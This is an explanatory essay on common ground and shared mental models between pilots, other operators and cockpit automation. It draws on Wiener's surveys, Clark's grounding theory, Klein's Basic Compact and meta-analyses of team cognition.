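# Common Ground Between People and Automated Systems: The Questions Operators Ask

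## Where the three questions come from

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties to a joint activity share and can assume the others share. Two people carrying a sofa down a staircase have a lot of common ground, and they add to it by talking. A person supervising an automated system has less to rely on, mainly displays, training and what they can infer from the machine's behaviour. Much of the research on how people manage comes from airline cockpits, where computers took over much of the flying during the 1980s. A lot of that research goes back to three questions that pilots kept asking.

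Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher at the University of Miami, recorded the three questions after a three-year study of crews at two US airlines who flew the Boeing 757. The 757 had a glass cockpit, in which computer-drawn screens replace many of the old dials. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, covered training, errors, workload and general attitudes, and found that the pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed views on how automation affected their workload and mistakes. He wrote that the most common questions in glass cockpits were "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and, looking ahead, "What will it do next?" This line, which Sarter and Woods (1993) quote in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, is a summary of his results and not a tally of remarks.

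Other writers word the questions differently. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, credits Wiener and his co-author Curry with four questions, adding "how did I get here?" and putting the "why" question in the present tense. The added question is useful because a pilot can know which setting the autopilot is in without knowing what led to it. Sarter and Woods's volume includes a paper titled "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" The present tense is useful because a pilot who asks "why is it doing that?" may still be able to act, whereas "why did it do that?" comes after the event. FlightGlobal reported aircrew folklore that "what's it doing now?" became the most frequent remark between pilots once glass cockpits arrived.

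### What the cockpit computer does

The flight management system (FMS) is the onboard computer that stores the flight plan and sends targets to the autopilot, which steers the aircraft, and the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust. Before departure, the pilots type the route, with its speeds and altitudes, into a keyboard and screen called the control display unit, which spreads the data over many pages. For quicker changes, they use the mode control panel, a row of knobs and buttons on which they dial in a heading, an altitude, a speed or a rate of climb or descent.

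A mode is a setting that determines how the system responds to inputs and conditions. In the most automatic modes, vertical and lateral navigation, the aircraft follows each target in the typed-in plan without further help. In a simpler mode such as heading select, it holds a single value until the pilot changes the value or the mode. Crews move up and down this range of modes, often during the busy climb and descent, so they rarely face a plain choice between "manual" and "automatic". Pitch, roll and thrust also have separate modes that run at the same time. The flight mode annunciator (FMA) displays the abbreviated names of the active modes and of the armed modes, which will engage when their conditions are met.

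Modes can change automatically as well as when a pilot presses a button. When a climbing aircraft reaches its target altitude, the system switches to holding that altitude. It also switches modes to keep the aircraft within safe limits. On the Boeing 737-300, if the rate of climb or descent that the pilot selected drives the airspeed out of range, the autopilot switches from vertical speed mode to level change mode. The rate of climb or descent may then change dramatically even though nobody has touched the controls.

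A very small action can trigger a mode change. Wiener (1993), in *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error*, reprinted a report from a crew approaching Atlanta on autopilot, following the radio beam that lines an aircraft up with the runway. The captain turned a knob to preset a heading in case they had to abandon the landing. Without either pilot realising it, he also pushed the knob in far enough to engage heading hold. The FMA text changed from "LOC TRK" to "HDG HLD", but the first officer did not notice, and the aircraft began to drift right. The steering bar on the main display stayed centred because it now showed agreement with the heading rather than the beam. The first officer caught the problem only when the aircraft failed to start down the glide path. At about the same moment, a controller told them they were drifting into the path of the parallel runway.

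Nothing in that aircraft had broken. Researchers use the term automation surprise for events like this, in which automation does something its operator did not expect, often while working as designed. They usually explain these surprises in terms of the operator's mental model, the working picture a person uses to explain and predict how a system behaves. The Australian Bureau of Air Safety Investigation's *Advanced Technology Aircraft Safety Survey Report* (1998) defines automation surprise as a weakness in the pilot's mental model. That seems too narrow for the Atlanta case, where both pilots may have understood heading hold but not known it was on. The Bureau acknowledges that the weakness need not be the pilot's fault, since a poorly displayed mode change can leave a pilot several steps behind the aircraft.

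Situation awareness, the wider notion, has three levels in Mica Endsley's standard account: perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it, and projecting how it will develop. Wiener's questions match these levels fairly well but not exactly, since understanding a situation involves more than knowing what caused the machine's last action. Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a system and how far it deserves trust in the given conditions. Surprises affect it directly. Some pilots told Sarter and Woods that they lost confidence in the cockpit's steering bars after the bars commanded manoeuvres that seemed wrong or needlessly abrupt.

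### How many pilots are surprised

Wiener mailed questionnaires to volunteer 757 pilots at the two airlines in 1986 and 1987, with the same 36 attitude statements each time. Pilots rated each statement on a five-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. Among those with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55% agreed that its automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20% that the FMS still had modes and features they did not understand.

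Several teams have since put the same two statements, or close variants, to other pilots. Sarter and Woods sent their version to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline and got 135 replies. Of those who replied, 67% reported surprises and 45% reported modes they did not understand. Sarter and Woods describe this as basically a replication of Wiener's result, but that description fits the first figure better than the second, which is more than double Wiener's. Experience with glass cockpits may explain some of the difference. Among respondents who had never flown one before, 54% said there were modes they did not understand, compared with 11% of those who had, though only 19 respondents were in the second group.

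The Australian survey was much larger. The Bureau of Air Safety Investigation distributed 5,023 forms through airlines in the Asia-Pacific region and received 1,268 back, mostly from Boeing pilots but including 191 from Airbus pilots. Automation still surprised 61% of respondents, and 15% said there were modes they did not understand (the Bureau's closing summary gives 9%, but its count of 195 pilots fits the higher figure). Airbus pilots reported more surprise than Boeing pilots (68% against 55% among captains), but they also had fewer hours on their aircraft, so the comparison is weak evidence about the two manufacturers' designs. At some time, 73% of respondents had selected the wrong mode by accident. Even so, only one in ten thought that automation had gone too far.

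In the same year, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward repeated part of Wiener's survey at another large US airline in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, using 15 of his statements and a new one about consulting the FMA. They distributed 2,909 forms to pilots of the 757 and the similar 767. Pilots returned 575, of which 562 were usable. On a scale where 3 is neutral and 5 is strong agreement, the statement about surprises averaged 3.37, slightly less agreement than among Wiener's pilots. The statement about modes not understood averaged 2.48, but pilots were split between agreeing and disagreeing, with relatively few in between.

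Pilots with more hours in automated aircraft agreed less with both statements. But the group as a whole still leaned towards saying that the automation surprised them, even though the average respondent had 2,657 hours in the 757 or 767 and had finished training on it five years earlier. Hutchins and colleagues also found a pattern of answers that they labelled "magic", after a word some pilots used in interviews. Pilots who fitted this pattern felt that automation helped them stay ahead of the aircraft, but also reported surprises and modes they did not understand.

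That combination may have become easier to fall into as pilots grew used to the technology. In a later study, published in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Flight Safety Digest* (1999), Wiener, Rebecca Chute and John Moses followed Continental Airlines pilots through their move to the 757. Of 150 volunteers, 99 completed all three questionnaires, the last at least a year after they began flying it. These pilots arrived with a more positive attitude to automation and less apprehension about the course than Wiener had seen in earlier field studies. The researchers thought this was partly because automation had by then proved itself. Yet the two 1998 surveys suggest that pilots' surprise at the automation had barely decreased.

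### What an attitude survey cannot show

In the three surveys that recorded how many forms were sent out, pilots returned between 15% and 25% of them. Pilots with a story to tell may have been more likely to reply, or less likely if the story embarrassed them, and there is no way to tell which. The statements also don't measure how often something happens. A pilot whom the autopilot surprised once last year and a pilot whom it surprises every week can both tick "agree".

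Researchers from the 1998 US replication raised a more awkward problem in *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, an undated draft. The draft describes interviews at a different airline with pilots who were about to train on the Airbus A320. Pilots with and without experience of automated aircraft voiced the same concerns, and those who had not yet flown the A320 could describe what an automation surprise on it would be like. They were drawing on what pilots as a community believe about automation, and the researchers suspected that people filling in a questionnaire do the same.

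To test the idea, they used the beliefs from the interviews to predict whether pilots would mostly share one view or split into two camps on each of ten survey statements. They got nine right, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because they had already seen the survey results. As the draft concedes, the shared beliefs could also have grown out of real flights and be true. Still, the result means that nobody can read 61% or 3.37 as a measurement of what happens in the air. They advised anyone who wanted to know that to "get out there and observe on the line".

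### Sorting the difficulties

Sarter and Woods had gone part of the way in work they first published in 1992. Their questionnaire asked pilots to describe particular incidents as well as to rate statements, and Sarter sat in on fifteen simulator sessions with ten crews who were learning to fly the 737-300. The result was a collection of specific difficulties, which they then related to Wiener's three questions. (Their later simulator experiment tested pilots' understanding directly.)

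They put ten reports under "what is it doing?" These concerned trouble keeping track of the active targets, meaning the speed, altitude or heading that the system is pursuing at that moment. The values on the mode control panel interact with those in the control display unit, which may be on a page that nobody has open. For example, if the pilots forget to dial a lower altitude on the panel, the aircraft will fly past the point where the stored plan has it descend, because the panel overrides the plan.

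The "why did it do that?" category included 28 reports of mode changes that no pilot had commanded, most often the switch out of vertical speed mode. A pilot who has difficulty following and understanding the system will also have difficulty with the third question, which is about predicting what comes next. In 25 reports, pilots said they could not picture the descent path that the computer had calculated, and so could not always anticipate what the aircraft would do to follow it. Others had entered a slower cruise speed without realising that the descent page kept the old one, so the aircraft sped up at the top of the descent when they expected it to slow down.

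Sarter and Woods give examples under each question but do not assign every report to one. Many reports fit none of the questions well, including 54 about entries that the computer rejected, largely because three slightly different software versions were in service at once. A single incident can also raise all three questions. In one, air traffic control had told a crew to level off at about 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew had not updated the cruise altitude in the computer. When they reached the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level even though everything was engaged. By the time they worked out why, the airspeed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. They then started the descent, and the computer made the aircraft descend at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its path, which raised the speed to the maximum limit and set off an alert at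 air traffic control.

Sarter and Woods traced most such difficulties to weak feedback and to incomplete or faulty mental models. Feedback was weak because a busy crew could not spare the effort to find and combine the necessary data, even when all of it was somewhere in the cockpit. In the training sessions, pilots soon learned what the researchers called recipes for standard tasks, but many still had gaps in their mental models of the whole system. A pilot could describe what the autothrottle does during a normal takeoff but struggle to say what it would do if the crew aborted the takeoff. The recipes were enough on most days, so pilots had little reason to learn more.

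The questions matter because someone who supervises automation has to keep deciding whether to leave it alone or step in, and each unanswered question turns part of that decision into a guess. The Atlanta crew left the autopilot alone because they did not know what it was doing. The crew whose plane stayed level lost 90 knots while they worked out why. Even a pilot who is sure that something is wrong may have to guess at the remedy, as happened on Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed off Indonesia in October 2018. When a faulty autopilot pushes a 737's nose down, pulling back on the control column stops the motor responsible. Pulling back does not stop the motor when it is driven by MCAS, a system new to the MAX, and the Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed. According to Barshi and colleagues, the pilots could answer neither what the system was doing now nor what it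 would do next. The captain countered MCAS with a thumb switch through 21 activations without saying so, then handed over the controls, and the first officer did not use the switch enough to hold the nose up.

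## How common ground is built, checked and repaired

The captain of Lion Air flight 610 held the nose up with a thumb switch but never told his first officer, even when he handed over the controls. Most of the theory about how people avoid such gaps in shared knowledge comes from Herbert Clark, a Stanford psychologist who studied ordinary conversation.

Clark's idea of common ground is stricter than "things we both know". Monk explains in *Common ground in electronically mediated communication* that a proposition p is common ground for a group if everyone in it has the information that p, and also the information that this whole condition holds. The definition refers to itself, so it expands into an endless series: everyone knows p, everyone knows that everyone knows p, and so on. Nobody works through the series in their head. The definition is meant to exclude cases where people hold the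 same belief without knowing that they share it. If two pilots each privately remember that they must stop at 11,000 feet, neither can count on the other to object when the aircraft goes past that altitude.

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) divides common ground into three parts, following Clark. Initial common ground is what people bring with them, such as training, the conventions of their trade and what they already know about each other. The public events so far are what has happened in front of everyone since they started. The current state of the activity is the scene as it now stands, including props such as the pieces on a chessboard.

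A shared scene can mislead people because they assume that others see what they see. Monk imagines an architect and a client discussing a house plan over a video link. The plan is too big for the screen, and the client scrolls to another part without realizing that the architect's view hasn't moved. When the client says "up there on the left", they misunderstand each other for some time before they notice.

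### Presenting and accepting

Grounding is the process by which people establish that they have understood each other well enough. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) divides each contribution to a conversation into a presentation and an acceptance. In one of its recorded examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara says "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and she then answers no. Alan's first sentence was only a presentation, and he had not succeeded in asking his question until Barbara accepted it. She completed the acceptance when she began to answer, since an answer was evidence that she had understood.

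After a presentation, the listener is in one of four states. In state 0 they have not noticed that anyone spoke, in state 1 they have noticed but not heard properly, in state 2 they have heard the words correctly, and in state 3 they have understood what the speaker meant. Barbara seems to have thought she was in state 3 for most of Alan's sentence and state 2 for the end of it, so she asked only about the end.

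Clark and Brennan argue that speakers look for positive evidence that they have been understood, as well as for signs of trouble. This evidence can be a nod or an "uh huh", a fitting next turn such as an answer, or unbroken attention. If every "uh huh" needed its own acknowledgement, no exchange could end. A fitting next turn avoids this problem because it shows understanding and moves the conversation on at the same time.

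How much evidence of understanding people want depends on what is at stake. Clark and Brennan's grounding criterion is that the speaker and listener both believe the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan gives the example of Don and Michael, who are meeting at a restaurant. If Don will be at the bar anyway and it hardly matters when Michael arrives, Don needs less evidence that they have understood each other.

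People also try to minimise the combined effort of both parties, which is known as the principle of least collaborative effort. It explains why speakers so often produce a clumsy sentence and let the listener help fix it instead of taking the time to compose a better one. It also explains why speakers prefer to correct their own slips, since a correction by the listener usually takes extra turns.

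When the exact words matter, people make an extra effort to confirm that they have understood each other. Clark and Schaefer studied British calls to directory enquiries and found that customers repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time. In another exchange, quoted by Clark and Brennan, a caller gives an address as number forty-nine, the person taking it down says "forty-one", and the caller says "nine". The repetition exposed the error, and the caller needed only one word to correct it.

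How much effort a technique takes depends on the medium. People talking face to face share a place, see and hear each other without delay, can both send signals at once and keep their turns in order. A letter lacks these advantages, but the writer can revise it and the reader can reread it. Clark and Brennan list eleven "costs" that change with the medium, including those of producing a message, delay, changing speakers and repairing a fault. A well-timed "okay" takes almost no effort in speech but can interrupt someone who is typing. Over aircraft radio, people hear each other without delay but can't see each other. Only one party can talk at a time, so pilots may say "over" to mark the end of a turn. They also can't go back over what was said unless somebody wrote it down.

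### A change of altitude

Controllers keep aircraft apart largely by assigning them altitudes that usually differ by at least 1,000 feet. Pilots may deviate from an assigned altitude by no more than 300 feet, so the grounding criterion for an altitude is high. Palmer, Hutchins and colleagues used pilots' reports to a NASA incident reporting scheme in *Altitude Deviations* (1993) to work out how a cockpit handles a change of altitude and where the process goes wrong.

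Suppose a controller clears an airliner at 18,000 feet to descend to 11,000. The pilot who is not flying reads the altitude back, and the controller listens for a mismatch. This is the directory-enquiries technique again. A correct readback is good evidence that the pilot heard the number (state 2), but weaker evidence that the pilot understood what the controller wanted (state 3). In one of the reports, a captain who found the descent steeper than expected asked the first officer whether a clearance to 11,000 feet had cancelled an earlier restriction at 13,000. The first officer replied that they had to cross the next fix, a point on the route, at 11,000. Palmer and colleagues note that the crew could have asked the controller to confirm this, but did not.

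After the readback, one pilot dials 11,000 into the mode control panel, and the panel's altitude window displays the number. The pilot flying selects a descent mode, the FMA shows the mode's name, and the aircraft starts down. On a Boeing, a light comes on 900 feet before the dialled altitude. If the aircraft later strays from that altitude by more than a few hundred feet, a light and a sound alert the crew.

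| Step of grounding | Controller and pilot | Pilot and automation |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the message arrived | Pilot answers the call | Digits change as the knob turns |
| Show its exact content | Pilot reads back the altitude | Window displays the altitude |
| Compare it with what the sender meant | Controller checks the readback | Pilot checks the window; the automation has nothing to compare it with |
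| Ask what the sender intends | Either can ask | No such step |
| Show uptake by acting | Aircraft descends on the controller's radar | FMA shows the mode; aircraft descends |
| Catch a later deviation | Ground system compares the aircraft with its assigned altitude | Alert compares the aircraft with the dialled altitude |

The automation does much of this, but it always starts from the dialled number. If the pilot dials 10,000 by mistake, the window displays 10,000, the light comes on 900 feet above 10,000, and the autopilot levels off there, 1,000 feet below where the controller expects the aircraft. All the evidence from the machine is positive. Catching the error takes someone who knows what the clearance was, either the other pilot or the controller, who has a ground system that pilots call "The Snitch".

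In the late 1980s, one major airline made up for the missing steps by adding grounding between the pilots. Hutchins describes the procedure in *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*. The pilot who sets the altitude says it aloud and points at the window until the other pilot reads out the number displayed there. Hutchins counts eight opportunities to detect an error, compared with four in the standard procedure. The count doesn't measure how many errors pilots caught, but the logic is sound, since an error shows up only when someone compares two versions of the same thing.

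A pilot can enter a correct number without conveying most of what they intend to the automation. In a February 2007 NASA incident report quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), a Boeing 757 was at 10,000 feet when the controller cleared it for an approach. The first officer dialled in 6,100 feet and selected flight level change as the descent mode. The captain noted that this mode offered no protection for the altitude restrictions further along the approach. A colleague told "6,100 feet" in that situation would probably have known about the restrictions, or asked.

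### The terms of working together

Klein and colleagues extend Clark's account from conversation to other things people do together. They define a joint activity as one in which people intend to work together and what each does depends on what the others do. Two musicians playing the same piece in different rooms are not engaged in a joint activity, because neither's playing depends on the other's.

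Joint activity rests on a usually unspoken agreement, called the Basic Compact, to do the work of coordinating. The parties agree to put aside some of their short-term goals, to watch for lost common ground and repair it, and to tell the others before they drop out. For example, Bob follows Alice home from a party because he does not know the way. If Alice has agreed to this, she drives more slowly than usual and avoids complicated short cuts. If she has only heard from someone else that Bob would be behind her, she may see him take a wrong turn, conclude that he now knows the way, and keep driving.

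The compact requires interpredictability, common ground and directability. Interpredictability means that each party can predict the others reasonably well and tries to be predictable in return. The parties need enough common ground to interpret each other's signals. Directability means that each party can change what the others are doing when conditions or priorities change.

Repair is difficult because people may not notice that they have lost common ground. Klein and colleagues use Clark's image of a ladder, with these rungs from bottom to top: attending to a signal, perceiving its content, understanding it and acting on it. Someone who acts on a message has probably read it, so it is fairly safe to infer a lower rung from a higher one, but inferring a higher rung from a lower one is risky. A brigade commander recognised this risk during an exercise. When a critical event appeared on a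 large map display that his staff could all see, he still radioed one of them to point it out, because he could not tell from the display whether that person had noticed.

The most common breakdown they describe begins when one person assumes that another knows something. The other person doesn't know it, and doesn't know that they are supposed to, so they don't ask. The first person then takes the silence as confirmation. In one flight simulation, the crew suspected that a fuel gauge was faulty. A real leak would have made one wing lighter, so the captain checked for one by asking the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no. The aircraft was handling badly, but he was managing to keep it level and assumed that the others already knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel.

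The same thing can happen with a machine. Klein and colleagues retell a simulator study that Sarter and Woods published in 2000. The pilots had programmed an approach to one runway, along with several altitude restrictions, when the controller switched them to the parallel runway. When they entered the new runway, the software deleted the restrictions, although they still applied. The only sign was that two indications disappeared from the displays. Of 18 experienced pilots, 4 never noticed or understood what had happened, and 12 of the other 14 could not recover before the aircraft broke the restrictions. The restrictions were still part of the public events so far for the pilots, but the software kept no record of them after the runway change.

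Klein and colleagues argue that automation has to show its targets, its changes and its upcoming actions, and that the people in charge have to be able to redirect it. The automation also has to show when it is in difficulty. If ice builds up on a wing, an autopilot can compensate without any outward sign until it is close to its limits, and the crew then takes over an aircraft that is already hard to control. A human pilot would have mentioned the growing effort. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, which tends to go off so early that it is a nuisance or too late to help much.

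A machine needs some way to detect that it is struggling before it can report it. Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues (2008) treat this as a separate requirement in *Progress Appraisal as a Challenging Element of Coordination*. They point out that machines can have detailed data about their internal workings and still have no measure of what those data imply for finishing the job. One modest approach is to give the machine landmarks. Software could compare its progress with expected results, much as a driver who should have crossed a bridge by now suspects a wrong turn. Another is a rule from earlier work on teams of software agents, which requires an agent to notify the others when a shared goal has been achieved or has become impossible or irrelevant.

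These requirements can conflict. A machine that adapts to its operator's habits may suit them better but become harder to predict. Every extra signal also takes up someone's attention, so a system that reported everything would violate the principle of least collaborative effort as badly as one that reported nothing.

### Where a person and a machine diverge

The cockpit cases involve automation that follows fixed rules. When a machine makes more of its own decisions, the gaps in common ground may change. Suppose a team of scientists is directing a rover in a distant desert. If they order each movement, they know its purpose, though they may misjudge the movement because they cannot see the rover's surroundings. If the rover chooses its own movements, they also have to work out why it chose them, so Wiener's "why did it do that?" becomes harder to answer. A more capable machine could therefore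 need more grounding. Klein and colleagues make the related point that the intelligence and autonomy of software agents make people less confident that they can predict them.

Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik (2022), in *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming*, describe in more detail where people and machines can diverge. They combine Clark's three parts with the different sources of common ground, such as shared perception, a shared history, common sense, and the facts, procedures and norms of a job. In their running example, an invented air-defence mission, a software agent's plan is to send a friendly aircraft to identify an unknown one by eye, but the human operator wants to send the same friendly aircraft on a routine patrol.

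Several different gaps could cause this disagreement, and each needs a different repair. The operator may not have noticed the unknown aircraft on a crowded screen, and so needs information. Or the operator may know that someone else is already dealing with it. In that case the agent needs the information, because if it sees only the patrol order, it could wrongly infer that the aircraft is harmless. Or new tactics may require crews to ignore aircraft that are not heading towards friendly forces, while the agent still has the old rule. Somebody then has to update the agent's rules, or the problem will come back on the next mission.

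Wray and colleagues rate two kinds of gap as the most serious in military systems: weak initial common ground, especially where tactics and unwritten norms keep changing, and the large differences in how people and machines perceive the world. For instance, an operator may give an order about "fast-moving threats" to an agent that has no definition of the phrase. The ratings are informed opinion, based on the researchers' experience of building such systems, conversations with other specialists and procurement documents rather than on a count of failures.

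Their proposed remedy is an agent that keeps separate models of what it knows, what the operator probably knows, and what they both know. It would compare these models and raise only the discrepancies that matter, because an operator could not cope with a query about every one. This would supply the step that the mode control panel lacks, but it is a design hypothesis that the paper does not test.

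### Whether a machine can be a teammate

One objection is that an altitude window can't be a party to common ground. It has no information about what the other parties know, which Clark's definition requires, and it doesn't commit to anything, which the Basic Compact requires. The computer scientist William Clancey made a version of this objection in 2004. According to Klein and colleagues, he argued that true collaboration requires the kind of consciousness that lets someone have a personal project, beyond a task assigned by somebody else. He preferred to call software agents "assistants".

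The objection matters in practice, for example when pilots interpret silence. Hutchins notes that when the pilot handling the radio fails to answer a controller, the other pilot learns something from it, because each knows what the other expects. The flight computer's silence after a runway change carries no such meaning. A pilot who takes it to mean that the restrictions still stand is assuming a shared understanding with the computer that does not exist.

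Klein and colleagues are sympathetic to Clancey but keep the vocabulary of teamwork because they think it may help designers build automation that causes fewer surprises. Their requirements also work as a checklist for inspectors, who can test whether a system announces a change before making it, whether it reveals that it is near its limits, and whether the operator can redirect it. This reads the requirements as functional, since none of the tests depends on whether the machine believes anything. The runway software fails the first test.

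This seems an adequate defence of the requirements, but it concedes a lot. Klein and colleagues accept that there is a "basic coordinative asymmetry" between people and machines. In 2004 they thought that no automation existing or in prospect could enter fully into a Basic Compact, and that future agents might at best be team members in the way a young child can be. In practice, the person has to do the repair work that the machine cannot. The commitment moves to the people who design and certify the system, who are not in the cockpit when it fails. Clancey himself later co-wrote the 2008 paper on progress appraisal, which uses the language of joint activity but describes its demands on machines as aspirations.

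On the functional reading, "teammate" is also easier to defend as a word for designers than for operators. Someone who takes it literally will expect a machine to carry an intention from one instruction to the next, as a colleague would. Changing the label might not help much, though. Klein and colleagues don't suggest that anyone had told the pilots in the runway study to think of the computer as a teammate, and most of them were still caught out.

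Monk contrasts two computers, which can communicate because engineers have given both the same code, with two people, who have no such complete code and have to work out what they mean as they go along. A pilot and a mode control panel fall in between. Engineers decided what the panel's inputs and displays mean before the flight, and the pilot cannot work out new meanings with the panel during it. Software agents that can ask their users what they mean have more room to do this. Most cockpit automation does not ask such questions, so the pilot needs a mental model good enough to make up for their absence.

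## What it means for a person and a machine to share a mental model

Research on shared mental models began with the observation that expert teams often coordinate without talking. Psychologists already used mental models to explain how one person understands a machine. In 1990, Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas extended the idea to teams, and they developed it with Sharolyn Converse in a 1993 chapter on how expert teams make decisions. They proposed that people with similar models of their work and of each other can predict what a teammate will need or do next, and so act before anyone asks.

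In one account, each team member has up to four mental models. The equipment model covers how the technical systems work, and the task model covers the procedures, the possible outcomes and how to handle them. The team interaction model covers roles and communication, such as which pilot answers the radio. The fourth covers what the other members are like, including their habits and beliefs. Later researchers often merge the four into a task model and a team model.

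An autopilot fits this scheme awkwardly. Knowing when the 737-300's autopilot will leave vertical speed mode belongs in the equipment model if the autopilot is a tool, and in the team model if it is a teammate. The knowledge is the same either way, and a pilot who lacks it will be just as surprised when the mode changes.

### Agreeing and being right

Two people's models can match without being correct. Suppose both pilots believe that the aircraft will start down at the descent point stored in the computer, whatever altitude is set on the mode control panel. Because they expect the same thing, neither speaks up as the point approaches. But the panel overrides the stored plan, and the aircraft stays level. Nancy Cooke, who studies how to measure team knowledge, warned in 2000 that team members "could have similar knowledge and they could all be wrong". *The role of shared mental models in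 human-AI teams*, a 2022 review by Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, quotes her warning. Researchers therefore distinguish similarity, which compares team members' knowledge with each other's, from accuracy, which compares each member's knowledge with a correct answer.

Sometimes a team only needs its members' mental models to be similar. People who meet in a corridor have to pass on the same side, but it doesn't matter which. Mental models of how an aircraft responds to its controls also have to be accurate, because agreement doesn't change how the aircraft responds.

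Specialisation complicates both measures, because nobody expects every team member to know everything. Cooke suggested scoring people only on what their own role requires, or only on what their teammates' roles require. In several kinds of team, she found that members learned more about each other's roles over time, and that performance improved along with this knowledge.

### Lasting knowledge and the current situation

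A mental model is lasting knowledge that a person can apply to many situations. Common ground also covers the current situation, so it needs constant updating. For example, a pilot with an accurate mental model may know that a runway change deletes altitude restrictions but can still fail to notice when it happens.

Two pilots can also have similar mental models without either of them realising it, which would not count as common ground in Clark's sense. Researchers who study teams use a separate measure, called perceived mutual understanding, for how similar people believe their mental models are.

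Experiments often fail to separate lasting knowledge from knowledge of the current situation. To test whether two pilots have the same model of air traffic procedures, a researcher might ask them what the controller will tell them next. Their answers may differ only because one of them missed a radio call. Andrews and colleagues accept such questions as a stand-in for questions about mental models, but only if the researcher allows for factors like limited attention and unreliable equipment.

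### How researchers measure sharing

Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so researchers first have to get people to express it, a step called elicitation. They may ask people to rate how closely pairs of concepts are related, arrange concepts in a map, sort cards into groups or fill in a questionnaire. Then they compare the results.

In an invented example, two pilots and an expert rate each pair of four concepts from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (closely related). The concepts are the altitude on the panel, the stored descent point, the start of the descent and the airspeed.

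| Pair of concepts | Captain | First officer | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel altitude and start of descent | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Stored point and start of descent | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Start of descent and airspeed | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Stored point and airspeed | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Panel altitude and stored point | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Panel altitude and airspeed | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If a rating of 5 or more counts as a link, the captain has three links and the first officer has the same three plus one more. A simple overlap score divides the number of links both people have by the number that at least one of them has, which gives the pilots 3/4, or 0.75. Each pilot's accuracy is their overlap with the expert. The captain and the expert have two links in common out of four, so the captain's accuracy is 0.50. The first officer's is 2/5, or 0.40. The pilots agree with each other more than either agrees with the expert,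 and both are missing the link between the panel altitude and the start of the descent.

Suppose an instructor teaches the missing link to the captain alone. The captain's accuracy rises to 3/4, but the overlap between the pilots falls to 3/5. The crew are better off, because the captain will now notice if nobody has dialled a lower altitude, yet a study that measured only similarity would record a decline.

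Instead of using a fixed cut-off, the widely used Pathfinder method drops the direct link between two concepts if a chain of closer links already connects them. A score called C then measures how closely each concept's neighbours match in the two people's networks, averaged across all concepts. For the pilots' original links, C is 0.67 instead of 0.75, so even the choice of formula affects how "shared" a model appears to be.

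All these methods can miss things because researchers measure only what they think to ask about. If nobody had included the panel altitude in the list of concepts, both pilots would have looked more accurate than they were. The questions can also change the answers by drawing a person's attention to something they had never considered.

### How strongly sharing predicts performance

*Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 23 studies of human teams. The correlation between the similarity of team members' mental models and team performance was 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This figure is based on 19 results from 1,363 teams and is corrected for unreliable measurement. Similarity would therefore account for about 11% of the variation in performance. Its correlation with team process, which includes activities such as coordination,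 planning and helping each other, was 0.22.

Both figures depended on how the researchers had elicited the models:

| Elicitation method | Correlation with performance | Correlation with process |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of how related concepts are | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Concept maps or card sorting | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Questionnaires | 0.39 | −0.05 |
| Analysis of people's own descriptions | 0.56 | One study only |

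DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus concluded that similarity between team members' mental models predicts performance however it is measured, but predicts process only when the method captures how people organise their knowledge. The broad pattern seems reasonable, but some of the numbers are uncertain. The 0.56 comes from two results covering 47 teams, and the results for questionnaires and process varied widely between studies. The researchers advised against detailed comparisons between methods until more studies were available.

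These are also correlations. Similar models may help a team work well, but working well together probably also makes people think more alike. Because the analysis left out studies that measured only accuracy, it cannot show whether similarity or accuracy matters more. One included study, by Lim and Klein, measured both in 71 military combat teams and found that each predicted performance.

*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, a larger analysis by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus from the same year, covered 65 studies and included transactive memory, in which team members know different things but each knows whom to ask. Transactive memory was more strongly related to performance (0.44) than shared mental models were (0.32). However, in a 2017 update by Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, also titled *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, knowledge that members had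 in common predicted performance better than knowledge spread among them, which was the better predictor of process.

Transactive memory may be the more useful of the two ideas for someone working with a machine. A pilot can't memorise everything in the flight management system but can learn what kinds of information it holds and when to doubt it.

### When one member is a machine

Andrews and colleagues distinguish four models in a team of one person and one machine, because each member can have a model of the task and a model of the other. The machine's task model is whatever part of it represents the outside world, so almost any AI system has one. The machine usually has no model of the person. An AI system built for a specific job makes no inferences about its user unless someone designs it to, and it can often do the job without them.

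Designers find it hard to give a machine a model of its operator. To judge whether operators are overloaded, for example, they have tried measuring heart rate, but it also changes for reasons unrelated to workload. They have also given operators a small extra task, such as pressing a button at intervals, and watched for their performance to slip, but the extra task can itself interfere with the work. Earlier "adaptive" automation mostly followed rules that designers had set in advance from research on people in general. Other programs reasoned explicitly about what a person knows and believes, but they were brittle and scaled poorly.

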